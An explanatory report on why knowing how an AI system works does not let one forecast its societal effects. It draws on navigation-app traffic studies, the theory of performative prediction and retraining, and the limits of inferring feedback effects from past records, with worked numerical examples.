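# Why understanding how an AI system works does not let us predict its effects on society

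## What separates understanding a system from forecasting its effects?

An AI system is software that turns inputs into outputs, such as a photograph into a label, a question into an answer, or a viewing history into a ranked list of videos. Computer scientists study how these systems produce their outputs. Economists, sociologists and political scientists study what happens to people, markets and institutions after a company or public body starts using one. The two kinds of knowledge are easy to confuse because, in much of engineering, understanding the mechanism lets people predict a great deal. Someone who understands a bridge's girders can predict what load it will bear, but not how many people will move to the far bank once it opens. Many questions about the social effects of AI likewise can't be answered from an understanding of the system's mechanism.

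Mechanistic transparency is knowledge of how a system turns inputs into outputs, including its code, its objective and the computations inside its trained network. A societal effect is a change in a population, market or institution that would not have happened if the system had not been deployed.

### Levels of transparency

Published code is the program as engineers wrote it. It shows the order of operations, such as which routes a navigation app considers before it ranks them, but if the system contains a trained network, the code doesn't include what the network has learned. A stated objective is the quantity that the developers want the system to raise or lower, such as minutes of travel. Companies differ in how much they disclose even about this objective. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) compares six routing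 options from four providers and describes the routing criterion for five of them, but has no description for Google Maps.

Trained weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training sets inside a network. Anyone who has the weights and the code can run the system on any input and see the output without knowing why the system produced it. Interpretability research tries to explain why by examining a trained network's internal computations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for calling such an explanation mechanistic. The explanation must concern the network's internal parts, and it must rest on interventions, in which researchers alter a part and observe how the network's behaviour changes.

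A company can release any of these without the others. The philosopher Kathleen Creel makes a similar point in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, though she divides the knowledge slightly differently: one can know which algorithm a program carries out, how the code carries it out, or how the program actually ran on a particular occasion, and there is no necessary connection between the three. Her account of the actual run includes the input data, which matters for forecasting because nobody has the input data for a future run. *Seeing without knowing*, which lists ten limitations of transparency as an ideal, also warns against equating seeing a system with being able to govern it.

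### From the model to society in five steps

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023) divides the evaluation of AI into three layers, each of which adds context: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. For misinformation, a capability test measures how often a model produces false statements. Whether those statements mislead anyone depends on who uses the model and whether the product labels its output, so finding out requires a study of human interaction. Whether public trust suffers is a question of systemic impact, and depends partly on institutions that check facts. For forecasting, a finer division into five steps is more useful: the system's internals, its outputs, exposure (what people are shown or told), individual response, and the aggregate effect, which feeds back into the next model.

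A route-finding app is a good example because only its outcome is complicated. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) counts navigation services as recommender systems, though the term is more often associated with posts, videos or products. A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user. In a scenario from *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a concert ends, an accident partly blocks the main road, and a small country road is empty.

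Suppose the app has two parts, a trained network that estimates the travel time on each stretch of road and a search procedure that picks the path with the lowest total time. An analyst who has the code, the objective, the weights and a full account of what the network computes knows everything about the app's internals. She can say what the app will recommend for any state of the roads she is given.

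To know the outputs, the analyst also needs to know the inputs. On this evening the speed readings show slow traffic on the main road and none on the country road, so the app displays 40 minutes for the main road and 20 for the country road. Those readings could have been wrong. In March 2026 Google Maps data wrongly showed the A3, a German motorway, as closed for more than half a day. According to the City of Wiesbaden's *False Report Circulated for Hours*, a large number of drivers left the motorway and burdened the city's streets. Even if the analyst had known exactly how the software handles a closed motorway, she could not have predicted from this that a closure was about to be reported. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024), a philosophical paper on explainable AI, lists unexpected inputs among the things that mechanistic explanations typically miss.

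Exposure depends on how many concertgoers have the app, how many open it, and how many are looking at a rival's app. The choice of app makes some difference. Cornacchia and colleagues found that the routes different services recommended for the same trip overlapped by 76.4% on average.

Each driver then decides whether to follow the app's route, and habit, trust and the sight of other drivers affect that decision. When a crash blocked the road to Denver's airport in 2019, Google Maps offered one driver a detour that would take 23 minutes instead of 43. The detour led down a dirt road that rain had turned to mud, and about 100 cars got stuck. She said in CBS News' *Google Maps Mishap* (2019) that she had hesitated, but guessed the road was fine because a line of other cars was taking it. Institutions also respond to the apps. During the Los Angeles wildfires of 2017, police feared that apps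 would steer drivers onto streets that were open because the neighbourhood was burning, and they advised caution with navigation apps near the fires, according to CBS News' *Navigation apps could pose risk in California wildfires* (2017).

The last step adds the drivers up, and it needs facts about how their choices interact. Some invented numbers show how much depends on them. Say 2,000 cars leave the concert. The main road takes 40 minutes whatever happens (in reality it would ease a little as cars left it). The country road takes 20 minutes when empty and one minute more for every 50 cars. If a share *f* of the drivers follows the app, the country road takes 20 + 40*f* minutes, and the average journey over all drivers takes

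*f*(20 + 40*f*) + (1 − *f*) × 40 = 40 − 20*f* + 40*f*² minutes.

| Share following the app | Minutes on the country road | Average journey, all drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 40 |
| 25% | 30 | 37.5 |
| 50% | 40 | 40 |
| 100% | 60 | 60 |

The app and its recommendation are the same in every row. If a quarter of the drivers follow it, the average journey gets two and a half minutes shorter; if all of them do, it gets twenty minutes longer. The analyst might find the country road's capacity in the app's map data, but she will not find *f*, the share of drivers who follow the recommendation. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (Toso, Frasca and Kibangou, 2023) reaches a related result with a proper traffic model, in which each route has limited capacity. Whether some of the traffic fails to get through and piles up at the starting point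 depends on the share of drivers who use the app.

The jam then produces new speed readings, which change the app's next recommendation and, if the developers train on them, the next version of the network. Kehrenberg and colleagues use this example to introduce performative prediction, in which acting on a prediction changes the outcome it was meant to predict. There is a mathematical theory of such predictions.

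A better app might predict the jam and spread the drivers over both roads, but it would need an estimate of *f* to do so. Cornacchia and colleagues assume that present services optimise each request separately, because the services can neither enforce nor predict drivers' compliance. If a future app did contain an estimate of *f*, the analyst could read it from the app, but she would still have to find out whether it was true of actual drivers.

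### What a forecast can be about

Predicting a system's effect can mean several things, some much easier than others. It can mean forecasting the direction of a change, its size, its timing, or who will bear it. It can also mean forecasting how outcomes would differ if a city's drivers used system B instead of system A.

Cornacchia and colleagues give figures for most of these, though from a simulation. They took trips from GPS records in Florence, Milan and Rome and asked the navigation services for routes. They then simulated the resulting traffic, raising the share of drivers who follow the recommendations from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The other drivers took the fastest route, with random deviations to mimic human error. For each share, they ran the simulation ten times with a different random choice of followers.

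Whether navigation apps raised or lowered carbon dioxide emissions depended on the city. In heavy traffic, with every driver following Google Maps, emissions in Milan fell by around a fifth compared with no use of the app. In Rome, heavy use of Google Maps raised them by about 2%, and heavy use of Bing Maps by about 9%. Cornacchia and colleagues suggest this is because the services moved traffic onto lightly used major roads in Milan but onto already busy ones in Rome. The size of the reduction also varied between cities. In light traffic, full adoption cut emissions by 2 to 5% in Florence and by 7 to 11% in Milan.

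Judging by the simulations, the people affected are those who live beside big roads. Highways and main arteries make up about 6% of the network, but their share of emissions rose from 18 to 36% in Florence and from 10 to 26% in Milan as adoption went from none to full. The study doesn't cover timing, since the researchers set the adoption rate by hand. Forecasting when Rome will pass its threshold would require a theory of how apps spread.

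TomTom offers an "eco" option whose stated objective includes fuel consumption. As more drivers used it, emissions still followed much the same curve as with the other services, because many drivers on the same fuel-saving road can jam it. In Rome, though, the benefit peaked when 70% of drivers used it, against 20% for Bing Maps. The stated objective therefore helped somewhat in ranking the services but was a poor guide to how any of them would affect the city's emissions.

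Cornacchia and colleagues had no access to the services' algorithms and based their forecasts on the services' outputs, assumptions about drivers and a model of the streets. Simulated drivers are a weak substitute for real ones, and the study leaves out how traffic changes the recommendations, which the researchers think makes their estimates too low. Full knowledge of how each service works would not have fixed either weakness.

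All these forecasts concern causal effects, meaning the difference between what happens with the system and what would have happened without it or with another in its place. Nobody can observe both outcomes, so the standard remedy is a randomised experiment, in which researchers decide by chance who gets the system and then compare the groups. This works less well on a road network than in a drug trial, because drivers without the app sit in the jams that drivers with the app create. Pappalardo and colleagues see the same difficulty wherever people influence one another, because the treatment always affects the comparison group to some degree.

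### Two reasons for failing to predict

A forecast about an AI system may fail because people did not understand the system well enough. Such gaps in understanding are common. Barez and colleagues report that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete because researchers find one pathway through the network that contributes to a behaviour but cannot tell how many others do. Most current methods for tracing these pathways explain the choice of a single token, roughly a word or part of one, but the behaviour that matters may span pages. More and better interpretability research would reduce such failures.

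The decisive facts may also lie outside the model. Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, discuss an algorithm that predicts which patients will return to hospital and underestimates the risk for one racial group. Inspecting the model might reveal that it relies heavily on each patient's healthcare costs in the past year, but it would not reveal that members of the group had low costs because they could not afford care. Smart and Kasirzadeh want to explain a model's outputs, and the missing fact they need already exists, but a forecaster often needs facts about choices that people have not yet made.

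We can separate understanding a system from forecasting its effects by supposing that we fully understand how it works and asking whether we could then predict what will happen. In the Denver case, full knowledge of how the app chose its routes might have shown that it took too little account of rain on unpaved roads, which would have justified a useful warning about detours in wet weather. But we still could not have predicted from it that a crash would block the airport road on a wet Sunday, or that so many drivers would follow one another into the mud.

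Real cases tend to mix the two like this, which makes it hard to say how much forecasts would improve with better interpretability. From here on, this report therefore mostly assumes complete knowledge of the model's internals, which is far more than the science can now provide. This assumption isolates the facts outside the model, because if a forecast still fails under it, further study of the network could not have prevented the failure.

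## What happens when a deployed model changes what it predicts?

The jam on the country road raises, on a small scale, the question of whether a public prediction can come true if people react to it. Economists and sociologists debated this question long before it came up in machine learning.

### The older debate about public forecasts

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone, because any forecast published with authority would itself cause economic activity and so change the outcome (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023). One of his examples was Sherlock Holmes's escape from Moriarty. If Holmes takes the train to Dover, Moriarty will try to catch him there, so Holmes should get off at an earlier stop. But Moriarty should expect that too, so Holmes has to change his plan again, and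 so on without end.

The sociologist Robert Merton, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), describes predictions that come true because people believe them. In his parable, a rumour spreads in 1932 that a sound bank is insolvent. Enough depositors believe it and withdraw their money that the bank fails. Merton contrasts this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. He adds that whoever started the rumour can cite the bank's failure as proof that they were right all along. Anyone who judges a deployed model only by its accuracy can make the same mistake, because a model can become accurate by causing what it predicts. In a footnote, he names the reverse case the "suicidal prophecy", which fails to come true because it changes how people behave.

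Both patterns can occur in hospitals. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, gives the example of a model that estimates a patient's chance of dying. If doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because the estimate is high, the patient may die as a result. A model that flags patients who are likely to be readmitted can have the reverse effect, because the hospital may follow up with them and keep them well.

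Morgenstern's conclusion was too strong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about election forecasts, proved that a forecast can stay correct after it is published. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a simple version of the proof. The outcome is a function R of the published forecast, and its graph fits in a square, with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side. If R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, the graph runs from the left edge to the right edge without a break, so it must somewhere meet the diagonal on which the outcome equals the forecast.

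If the app in the concert example publishes a forecast for the country road, drivers will respond to it. Assume the share who take the road falls at a steady rate from everyone at a forecast of 20 minutes to no one at 40. As before, the journey on this invented road takes 20 minutes plus 40 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers on it. With a forecast of 20 minutes, everyone takes the road and the journey takes 60. With a forecast of 40, the road is empty and the journey would take 20. With a forecast of 33⅓, a third of the drivers take the road and the forecast is correct.

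The proof shows that this number exists but doesn't show how to find it. Palacio-Vera points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (2023) that the forecaster would have to know R, including how much people will believe the forecast, and might never find that out. If only half as many drivers respond, the correct forecast for the same road is 30 minutes. Trial and error may not help. If the app starts at 20 minutes and then always publishes the road's latest travel time, it will alternate between 20 and 60 forever.

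Palacio-Vera also shows that it matters who receives the forecast. He distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, from "trackers", who do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. Where nearly everyone is a tracker, a fully believed public forecast can be correct even if no forecast kept private could be. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a limit to the 1954 result. In his model of an economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

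### The distribution map

The usual theory of machine learning assumes that a model's data come from a fixed source that its predictions cannot affect. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) dropped this assumption in *Performative Prediction*. The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where it refers to sentences such as "I promise" that perform an action instead of describing one (Kehrenberg and colleagues).

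The framework's central idea is the distribution map, D(θ). Here θ (theta) stands for the model's parameters, such as a network's weights, and D(θ) is the distribution of data that results when the model with those parameters is in use. The data include people's features and their outcomes, and either can change in response to the model. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. Applicants may also rearrange their finances to get a better score.

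D describes the entire social response, and Perdomo and colleagues generally assume that the decision maker doesn't know it. A bank could design the model, train it and publish every parameter without knowing D.

We compare models using a loss, which measures how badly a model predicts a given case. Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the average loss of model θ on the data the world produces when some model φ (phi) is in use.

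| Term | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Performative risk | PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)) | The model's average loss on the data that its own deployment produces |
| Performative stability | θₛ minimises Risk(θ, D(θₛ)) | No model fits the data from this model's deployment better than this model does |
| Performative optimality | θₒ minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)) | No other model would have a lower loss after its own deployment |

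A company can check whether its model is stable by retraining on current data and seeing whether it gets the same model. Checking whether a model is optimal is much harder, because the company would need to know how each alternative model would perform on the data that deploying that alternative would produce. This requires knowing D for models that nobody has deployed.

Strictly, D takes the exact parameters as its input, which makes the proofs easier. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that most people never see the parameters and react to the outputs, as drivers do. If two networks gave the same output for every input, users who saw only the outputs would have no reason to treat them differently, however much the networks differed inside. But people sometimes learn how a model works, and they can respond to that too. In one of the survey's examples, families find out that a model of student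 success uses the number of books in the home, so they buy books. Publishing how a model works can therefore change its effects.

### One visible model in three societies

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. An invented school makes the arithmetic easier to picture. Let x be 1 for pupils with good past marks and −1 for the rest, in equal numbers. The model predicts that a pupil will pass with probability

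f(x) = θx + 1/2,

and the true probability, once the school uses the model, is

1/2 + μx + εθx.

The number μ measures how much past marks matter without the model, and ε measures how strongly the predictions change the results. If ε is positive, the predictions are partly self-fulfilling, perhaps because teachers give more attention to pupils they expect to pass. If ε is negative, the school may be moving teachers from strong pupils to weak ones.

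Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2, and loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the result (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail). A developer who ignores feedback will choose θ = μ = 0.2. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.333.

| Model | Predicted pass rate for x = 1 | Actual pass rate for x = 1 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores feedback, θ = 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.194 |
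| Stable, θ = 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.188 |
| Optimal, θ = 0.333 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.183 |

The optimal model predicts the pass rate incorrectly. It exaggerates the difference between the two groups, which increases the real difference, and lopsided results are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways of lowering performative risk. Learning means fitting present conditions better, and steering means changing the world so that it is easier to predict. On the data that the stable model produces, the optimal model would have a higher loss than the stable one (0.194 against 0.188), so its whole advantage comes from steering.

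We now keep the model fixed at θ = 0.25 and change the society around it. In every row, the model predicts a pass rate of 0.75 for the stronger group and 0.25 for the weaker group.

| Society | Actual pass rate, x = 1 | Actual pass rate, x = −1 | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 50 points |
| ε = 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 40 points |
| ε = −0.2 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 30 points |

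If the model had instead given every pupil a probability of one half (θ = 0), the gap would have been 40 points in all three societies. So the same model widens the gap by ten points in one society, leaves it unchanged in another and narrows it by ten points in the third. Even with a model this transparent, a single number that anyone can read, we cannot work out the direction or size of its effect from the model alone. We also could not distinguish the three societies using results from before its deployment.

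### When retraining settles down

Companies commonly retrain their models when the data change. Perdomo and colleagues study an idealised version of this, in which developers deploy a model, collect the data that result, fit the best model to those data, deploy it, and repeat. Each new model θₜ₊₁ is the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θₜ)), where D(θₜ) is the data distribution that results from deploying the previous model θₜ.

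With ε = 0.2, the best fit to the school's new data is always θₜ₊₁ = 0.2 + 0.2θₜ. Starting from 0.2, retraining gives 0.24, then 0.248, then 0.2496, approaching the stable value of 0.25. Each round cuts the remaining distance to a fifth of what it was. With ε = −0.2, the values go 0.2, 0.16, 0.168, 0.1664 and approach a stable value of about 0.1667, alternating above and below it.

Whether this works in general depends on how strongly the data respond to a change of model. Perdomo and colleagues call a distribution map ε-sensitive if, for any two models θ and φ,

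W₁(D(θ), D(φ)) ≤ ε‖θ − φ‖.

The left side is the "earth mover's distance" between the two distributions, which treats each as a heap of earth and measures the least work needed to reshape one into the other, counting how much earth moves and how far. The right side includes the distance between the two sets of parameters. A small ε means that similar models always produce similar data.

The convergence theorem also uses two properties of the loss. It must be strongly convex, which means that as a function of the parameters it is shaped like a bowl, with a curvature of at least γ (gamma) everywhere. It must also be smooth, which means that the slope of the bowl changes by at most β (beta) for each unit of change in the data or the parameters. If both hold and

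ε < γ/β,

retraining leads to a single stable model from any starting point, and every round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ. For the school, γ and β both equal 2, so the factor is just ε, the fifth that appeared in the sequence.

The proof compares two starting models whose parameters are a distance d apart. By ε-sensitivity, the data they produce differ by at most εd, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most βεd. Since the average loss has curvature of at least γ, its lowest point shifts by at most βεd/γ. Retraining moves each model to the lowest point of its own average loss, so the retrained models are at most εβ/γ times as far apart as before. If that factor is below 1, repeated retraining keeps bringing the models closer together, and the Banach fixed-point theorem guarantees that they converge to the same fixed point.

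Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the assumptions is missing:

- **Too strong a response.** Even with a well-behaved loss, retraining can fail once ε reaches γ/β. The road app that alternates between 20 and 60 minutes fails for this reason, because each minute of error in one forecast causes two minutes of error in the next.
- **A response that jumps.** Suppose the outcome is 1 when the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise. Retraining then gives 1, 0, 1, 0 without end, and no stable model exists. The continuity condition of 1954 ruled out the same kind of jump.
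- **No strong convexity.** If the loss is a straight line instead of a bowl, the best parameter is always at one end of the permitted range. In their example retraining flips between 1 and −1 however small ε is, unless it happens to start at exactly 0.
- **No smoothness.** A slight shift in the data can then change the slope of the loss sharply, and the best model may move a long way in response.

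Developers can work out γ and β from the loss function and the range of values that the data can take. They can also raise γ by adding a penalty on large parameters, though this changes which model counts as best. But ε depends on how much borrowers, drivers or teachers change their behaviour when the model changes, so it can't be found by studying the model alone. A trustworthy upper limit on ε would be enough for the theorem, even without full knowledge of D, but that limit would have to come from evidence about people. The theorem doesn't apply directly to large neural networks, because their loss is not convex in the parameters.

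Perdomo and colleagues also simulated retraining using real credit records. The records don't show how applicants would react to a different model, so the researchers supplied a formula in which each applicant weighs a lower predicted risk of default against the effort of changing their finances. Under this formula, any feature that applicants can change moves by ε times the weight the model gives it. The researchers had to choose ε themselves, and they ran the simulation with several values.

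### Stable models can be bad ones

A model can be stable, meaning that retraining no longer changes it, and still be a bad model. Its developers may take stability as a sign that it is good, and Perdomo and colleagues give some support for this by proving that stable and optimal models lie close together if ε is small and the loss doesn't change too fast as the data change. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example where these conditions don't hold and the stable model is the worst one available.

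In the paper's example, the outcome is always z = εθ and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². Set β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.8, and let θ range from −1 to 1. Retraining must converge because ε < γ/β. Each round multiplies θ by 0.8, so a model that starts at θ = 1 moves to 0.8, then 0.64, and eventually towards 0. But the performative risk, which is the loss after deployment, is −0.3θ². It rises from −0.3 to −0.19, then −0.12, and eventually towards its maximum of 0. (The losses are negative only because of how the example defines them, and only the comparison between models matters.) At every round, the developers would see the new model fit the latest data better than the old one did, while the loss after deployment kept getting worse. This can happen whenever ε lies between γ/2β and γ/β, the upper half of the range in which the theorem guarantees convergence.

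Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to someone in an online echo chamber, who hears only agreement and learns nothing about how people outside it would respond to the same views.

Stability and optimality both concern the forecaster's loss and leave out the interests of the people the forecasts affect. If a hospital withdrew treatment from every patient a model marked as likely to die, and all of them died, the model would look very accurate on the resulting data, and retraining would give no reason to change it. A social forecast has to include outcomes that the loss function may not count, such as how many of those patients would have lived with treatment.

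### Societies that remember and change

In the original framework, D does not change over time, so deploying a model today has the same effect as deploying it next year, whatever came before. Perdomo and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. It keeps the mathematics manageable but leaves out how long the data take to respond to a model. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the framework only supposes that the data reach D(θ) at some point and then stay there. Traffic might settle within hours of a new recommendation, while borrowers could take years to learn what a new credit model rewards.

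One extension lets society respond gradually. In each period, a share λ (lambda) of the population stays as it was while the rest responds to the current model, so the new distribution is λ times the old one plus (1 − λ) times D(θ). Suppose this happens monthly in the school example, with λ = 0.9, ε = 0.2 and the stable model in use. The pass rate of the stronger group rises from 0.70 towards 0.75, reaching 0.705 after one month and about 0.736 after a year. An evaluator who measured the change after one month would find only a tenth of the eventual effect. To forecast the timing, we need to know λ, which is another fact about society.

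The world also changes for reasons unrelated to the model. Fybish and Susnjak mention the ageing of a hospital's patients as an example. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine the two sources of change in one formula:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ)D(θ) + αₜPₜ.

Here Pₜ is the distribution set by outside forces at time t, and αₜ (alpha) is its share of the data. The stable model now changes as Pₜ changes, so retraining is always a step behind. Lee and Zrnic prove an upper limit on the total extra loss from this lag, and the limit grows with the total distance the stable model moves. Retraining therefore copes well with slow drift but may do badly when conditions change quickly. Outside forces can also help. If half of the data never depend on the model, retraining can tolerate an ε twice as large.

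De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, make the more basic criticism that the literature treats performativity as a technical problem with an equilibrium as its solution, whereas in practice a model, the staff who use it and the institution around them keep changing one another. They cite a prosecutor's office that uses a model's scores to prioritise cases. The scores affect which witnesses the office interviews and which evidence it analyses, and so which cases turn out to be strong.

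Newer versions of the theory only partly address this. Lee and Zrnic let outside conditions drift, but in their version the way society responds to the model never changes. If prosecutors came to trust the scores more after a year of using them, ε would change, and a careful measurement from the first year would be out of date. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite work by Góis and colleagues that lets trust fall when predictions prove inaccurate. Extensions like this make the theory more realistic, but each adds a quantity that someone must measure outside the model.

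Researchers have measured very little of this so far. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has recorded a real distribution map by deploying one model after another and collecting the data each produced. Such a record would cover only the models someone had deployed, and making it could be very expensive or even unethical. Most experiments in the field, like the credit simulation, therefore rely on social responses that the researchers wrote themselves.

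## If the model is fully known, can past records reveal its effect?

Many organisations have used a predictive model for years and kept records of the people it scored and what happened to them. Even with unlimited records of this kind and a complete understanding of the model, an analyst often could not work out how its predictions had affected people.

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study a simplified case. A person's features, meaning the recorded facts that the model uses, stay the same whatever the model predicts. The prediction can change the person's outcome, but nothing else about the model can. The analyst wants to know the average outcome for people with features x if someone set their prediction to a chosen value ŷ:

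M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)].

The "do" marks an intervention that sets the prediction a person gets, rather than an observation of it. If she knew M, she could evaluate a new model before deployment by putting its predictions into the formula.

### Many explanations for the same records

Suppose a school records each pupil's past mark x on a scale from 0 to 1. Its model predicts the final mark with the rule f(x) = x, and every prediction turns out to be exactly right. Perhaps past marks determine final marks and nobody pays attention to the predictions, so that Y = x. Or perhaps teachers' expectations matter as much as past marks, so that Y = 0.5x + 0.5 × prediction. Because the prediction always equals x, both formulas fit the records perfectly. So does

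Y = (1 − b)x + b × prediction

for any number b, which measures how strongly the predictions affect the marks.

The school now switches to the rule f(x) = 0.5x, which predicts 0.4 for a pupil whose past mark is 0.8.

| Strength of feedback | Pupil's final mark under the old model | Final mark under the new model |
|---|---|---|
| b = −0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| b = 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| b = 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
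| b = 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The school can't even tell from its records whether the new model would raise or lower this pupil's mark. It would need to compare pupils who had the same past mark but received different predictions, and there are no such pupils. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the same problem arises with any deterministic model, meaning one that always gives the same prediction for the same features, unless the analyst can make further assumptions. The effect is not identifiable, which means that collecting more data of the same kind could not settle the causal question, because records from another million pupils would fit all the formulas equally well.

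Full knowledge of the model doesn't help here. If the school had never saved its predictions, the analyst could use the model to recalculate them all from x, but they would add no information beyond x itself.

A model can fit past records well and still be wrong about the effect of predictions. In a simulation, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues took features from US census data, chose their own formula for how predictions affect outcomes, and generated 200,000 records using a deterministic linear model to make the predictions. They then trained a second model to predict the outcomes from both the features and the predictions. In this second model, the outcome depended entirely on the predictions. It fitted the old records, but once the researchers changed the model making the predictions, it gave large errors, and a model trained on the features alone did better.

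### How far old data can mislead

Ignoring the predictions has a cost too, and there is a formula for it. Suppose the outcome is some function of the features plus b times the prediction, and the analyst fits the best possible model of outcomes to data from the old system. If the organisation then deploys a new system, her average squared error rises by

b² × the average of (f_old(x) − f_new(x))².

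For other well-behaved measures of loss, the increase lies between two fixed multiples of this quantity. In the school with b = 0.5, the two models' predictions for the pupil with x = 0.8 differ by 0.4. The analyst expects a final mark of 0.8 but the pupil gets 0.6, so the squared error is 0.04, which equals 0.5² × 0.4². Doubling either the feedback strength or the distance between the models quadruples the extra error.

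An analyst who knows both models and has the feature data can calculate the distance between their predictions, but not b. She can still make a limited forecast. If two models give nearly the same prediction for everyone, replacing one with the other will change little unless the feedback is very strong. She can't do this for a first deployment, because there is no earlier model to compare with.

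### Three ways out

The simplest way to identify the effect is to add random noise to the predictions. If the school did this, some pupils with a past mark of 0.8 would get a prediction of 0.7 and others 0.9, and the difference in their results would show the value of b. Some systems already add noise to protect privacy. In the census simulations even a little noise was enough, although the researchers had plenty of data. But the noise has to be large enough to cover the predictions the new model would make. Results for predictions between 0.7 and 0.9 don't show what a prediction of 0.4 would do, unless the analyst assumes the same pattern continues. Institutions also have reasons not to randomise. A lender would have to set applicants' interest rates partly by chance, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say regulation currently rules out.

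The effect can also be identifiable when the model is overparameterised, meaning here that it is more complex than the direct relationship between features and outcomes. Suppose the school's model is f(x) = x², and the analyst knows that past marks affect final marks in a straight line. Any curve in the results must then come from the predictions, so if the records follow Y = 0.5x + 0.5x², she can conclude that b = 0.5. But the records could be identical if past marks had a curved effect of their own and no teacher ever looked at a prediction. She can confirm that the model's rule is curved by studying it, but not that the direct effect of past marks is straight. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues expect such mismatches in complexity to be common, since nothing forces the model and the direct relationship to have a similar shape.

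Past records can also reveal a model's effect when the model outputs categories. Pupils just above and just below the threshold for a label such as "high risk" are nearly identical except for the label, so a jump in outcomes at the threshold is probably the label's effect. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. To extend the result to pupils far from the threshold, the analyst has to assume that the effects of features and labels add together.

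These methods all assume that one person's prediction doesn't affect anyone else's outcome. That assumption fails on the country road, where giving one driver a new forecast has a very different effect from giving it to everyone. The methods also assume that people don't change their features in response to the model. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore recommend changing models in small steps. They also urge organisations to save each prediction with its outcome, a pairing that few public datasets include.

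### Forecasts that stay valid

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives a much more optimistic result about prediction under feedback. It proves that a forecaster can always find forecasts that influence outcomes and are still valid, using a manageable amount of data and computing. Unlike the 1954 proofs, Perdomo's includes a method for finding such forecasts. It works even if people's response to a forecast changes abruptly, as long as the outcomes lie within a limited range and the features don't react to the forecast.

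Validity here means multicalibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, among all the cases given a 70% chance, the event happens 70% of the time. A multicalibrated forecaster also meets this standard within many groups, such as girls, pupils at small schools or pupils with poor attendance. Formally, the forecaster chooses a collection of test functions c and requires that for every one of them

|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε,

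where p is the forecast, y is the outcome and ε is a small tolerance. If c is 1 for the members of a group and 0 for everyone else, the condition means that the forecast errors within that group nearly cancel out. A larger collection of tests sets a stricter standard.

The method forecasts for one person at a time and observes each outcome before making the next forecast. For each new person, it weights every past error by how similar that case was in its features and its forecast. It searches for a forecast at which the weighted errors add up to zero. If past outcomes in similar cases were mostly higher than forecast, this raises the new forecast. After n people, the method has produced n forecasting rules, and the finished forecaster picks one of them at random for each new person. The remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it requires about four times as many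 people.

This works without any knowledge of the distribution map D, the rule for how data respond to a deployed model, because the one-at-a-time procedure's guarantee holds even against an opponent who sees each forecast and then chooses the outcome that makes it look as bad as possible. The guarantee also covers people who react to forecasts, since they can't cause more trouble than that opponent.

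The forecaster needs to observe outcomes that occurred under the forecasts it issued. Inspecting the model can't replace these observations, because the forecasting rules are built from past errors, and those errors depend on how people responded to the forecasts. A loan may default years after the forecast, so collecting enough outcomes could take a very long time.

A multicalibrated forecast can also be useless. In Perdomo's example, each person receives a forecast p of the probability of some event. If p is at most 0.5, the true probability becomes p + 0.01, and if p is higher, it becomes p − 0.01. No single forecast is exactly right. But a forecaster who switches at random between 0.5 and a number slightly above it is right on average, and passes, to within any tolerance, every test that is continuous in p. The event then happens about half the time, and the forecast is always about 50%,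 so it explains none of the variation in outcomes. Its average squared error is about 0.25, the highest any forecast could have here. If the forecaster had always announced 0, the event would have happened 1% of the time, and the error would have been 0.01.

Perdomo proves that multicalibrated forecasts are performatively stable, so data collected under them give no reason to change them. A company that issued the 50% forecasts could truthfully report that they were well calibrated and never discover that a different forecast would have almost eliminated the event. The theorem guarantees valid predictions of what happens when the company issues its forecasts, but calibration alone doesn't show what would have happened without them.

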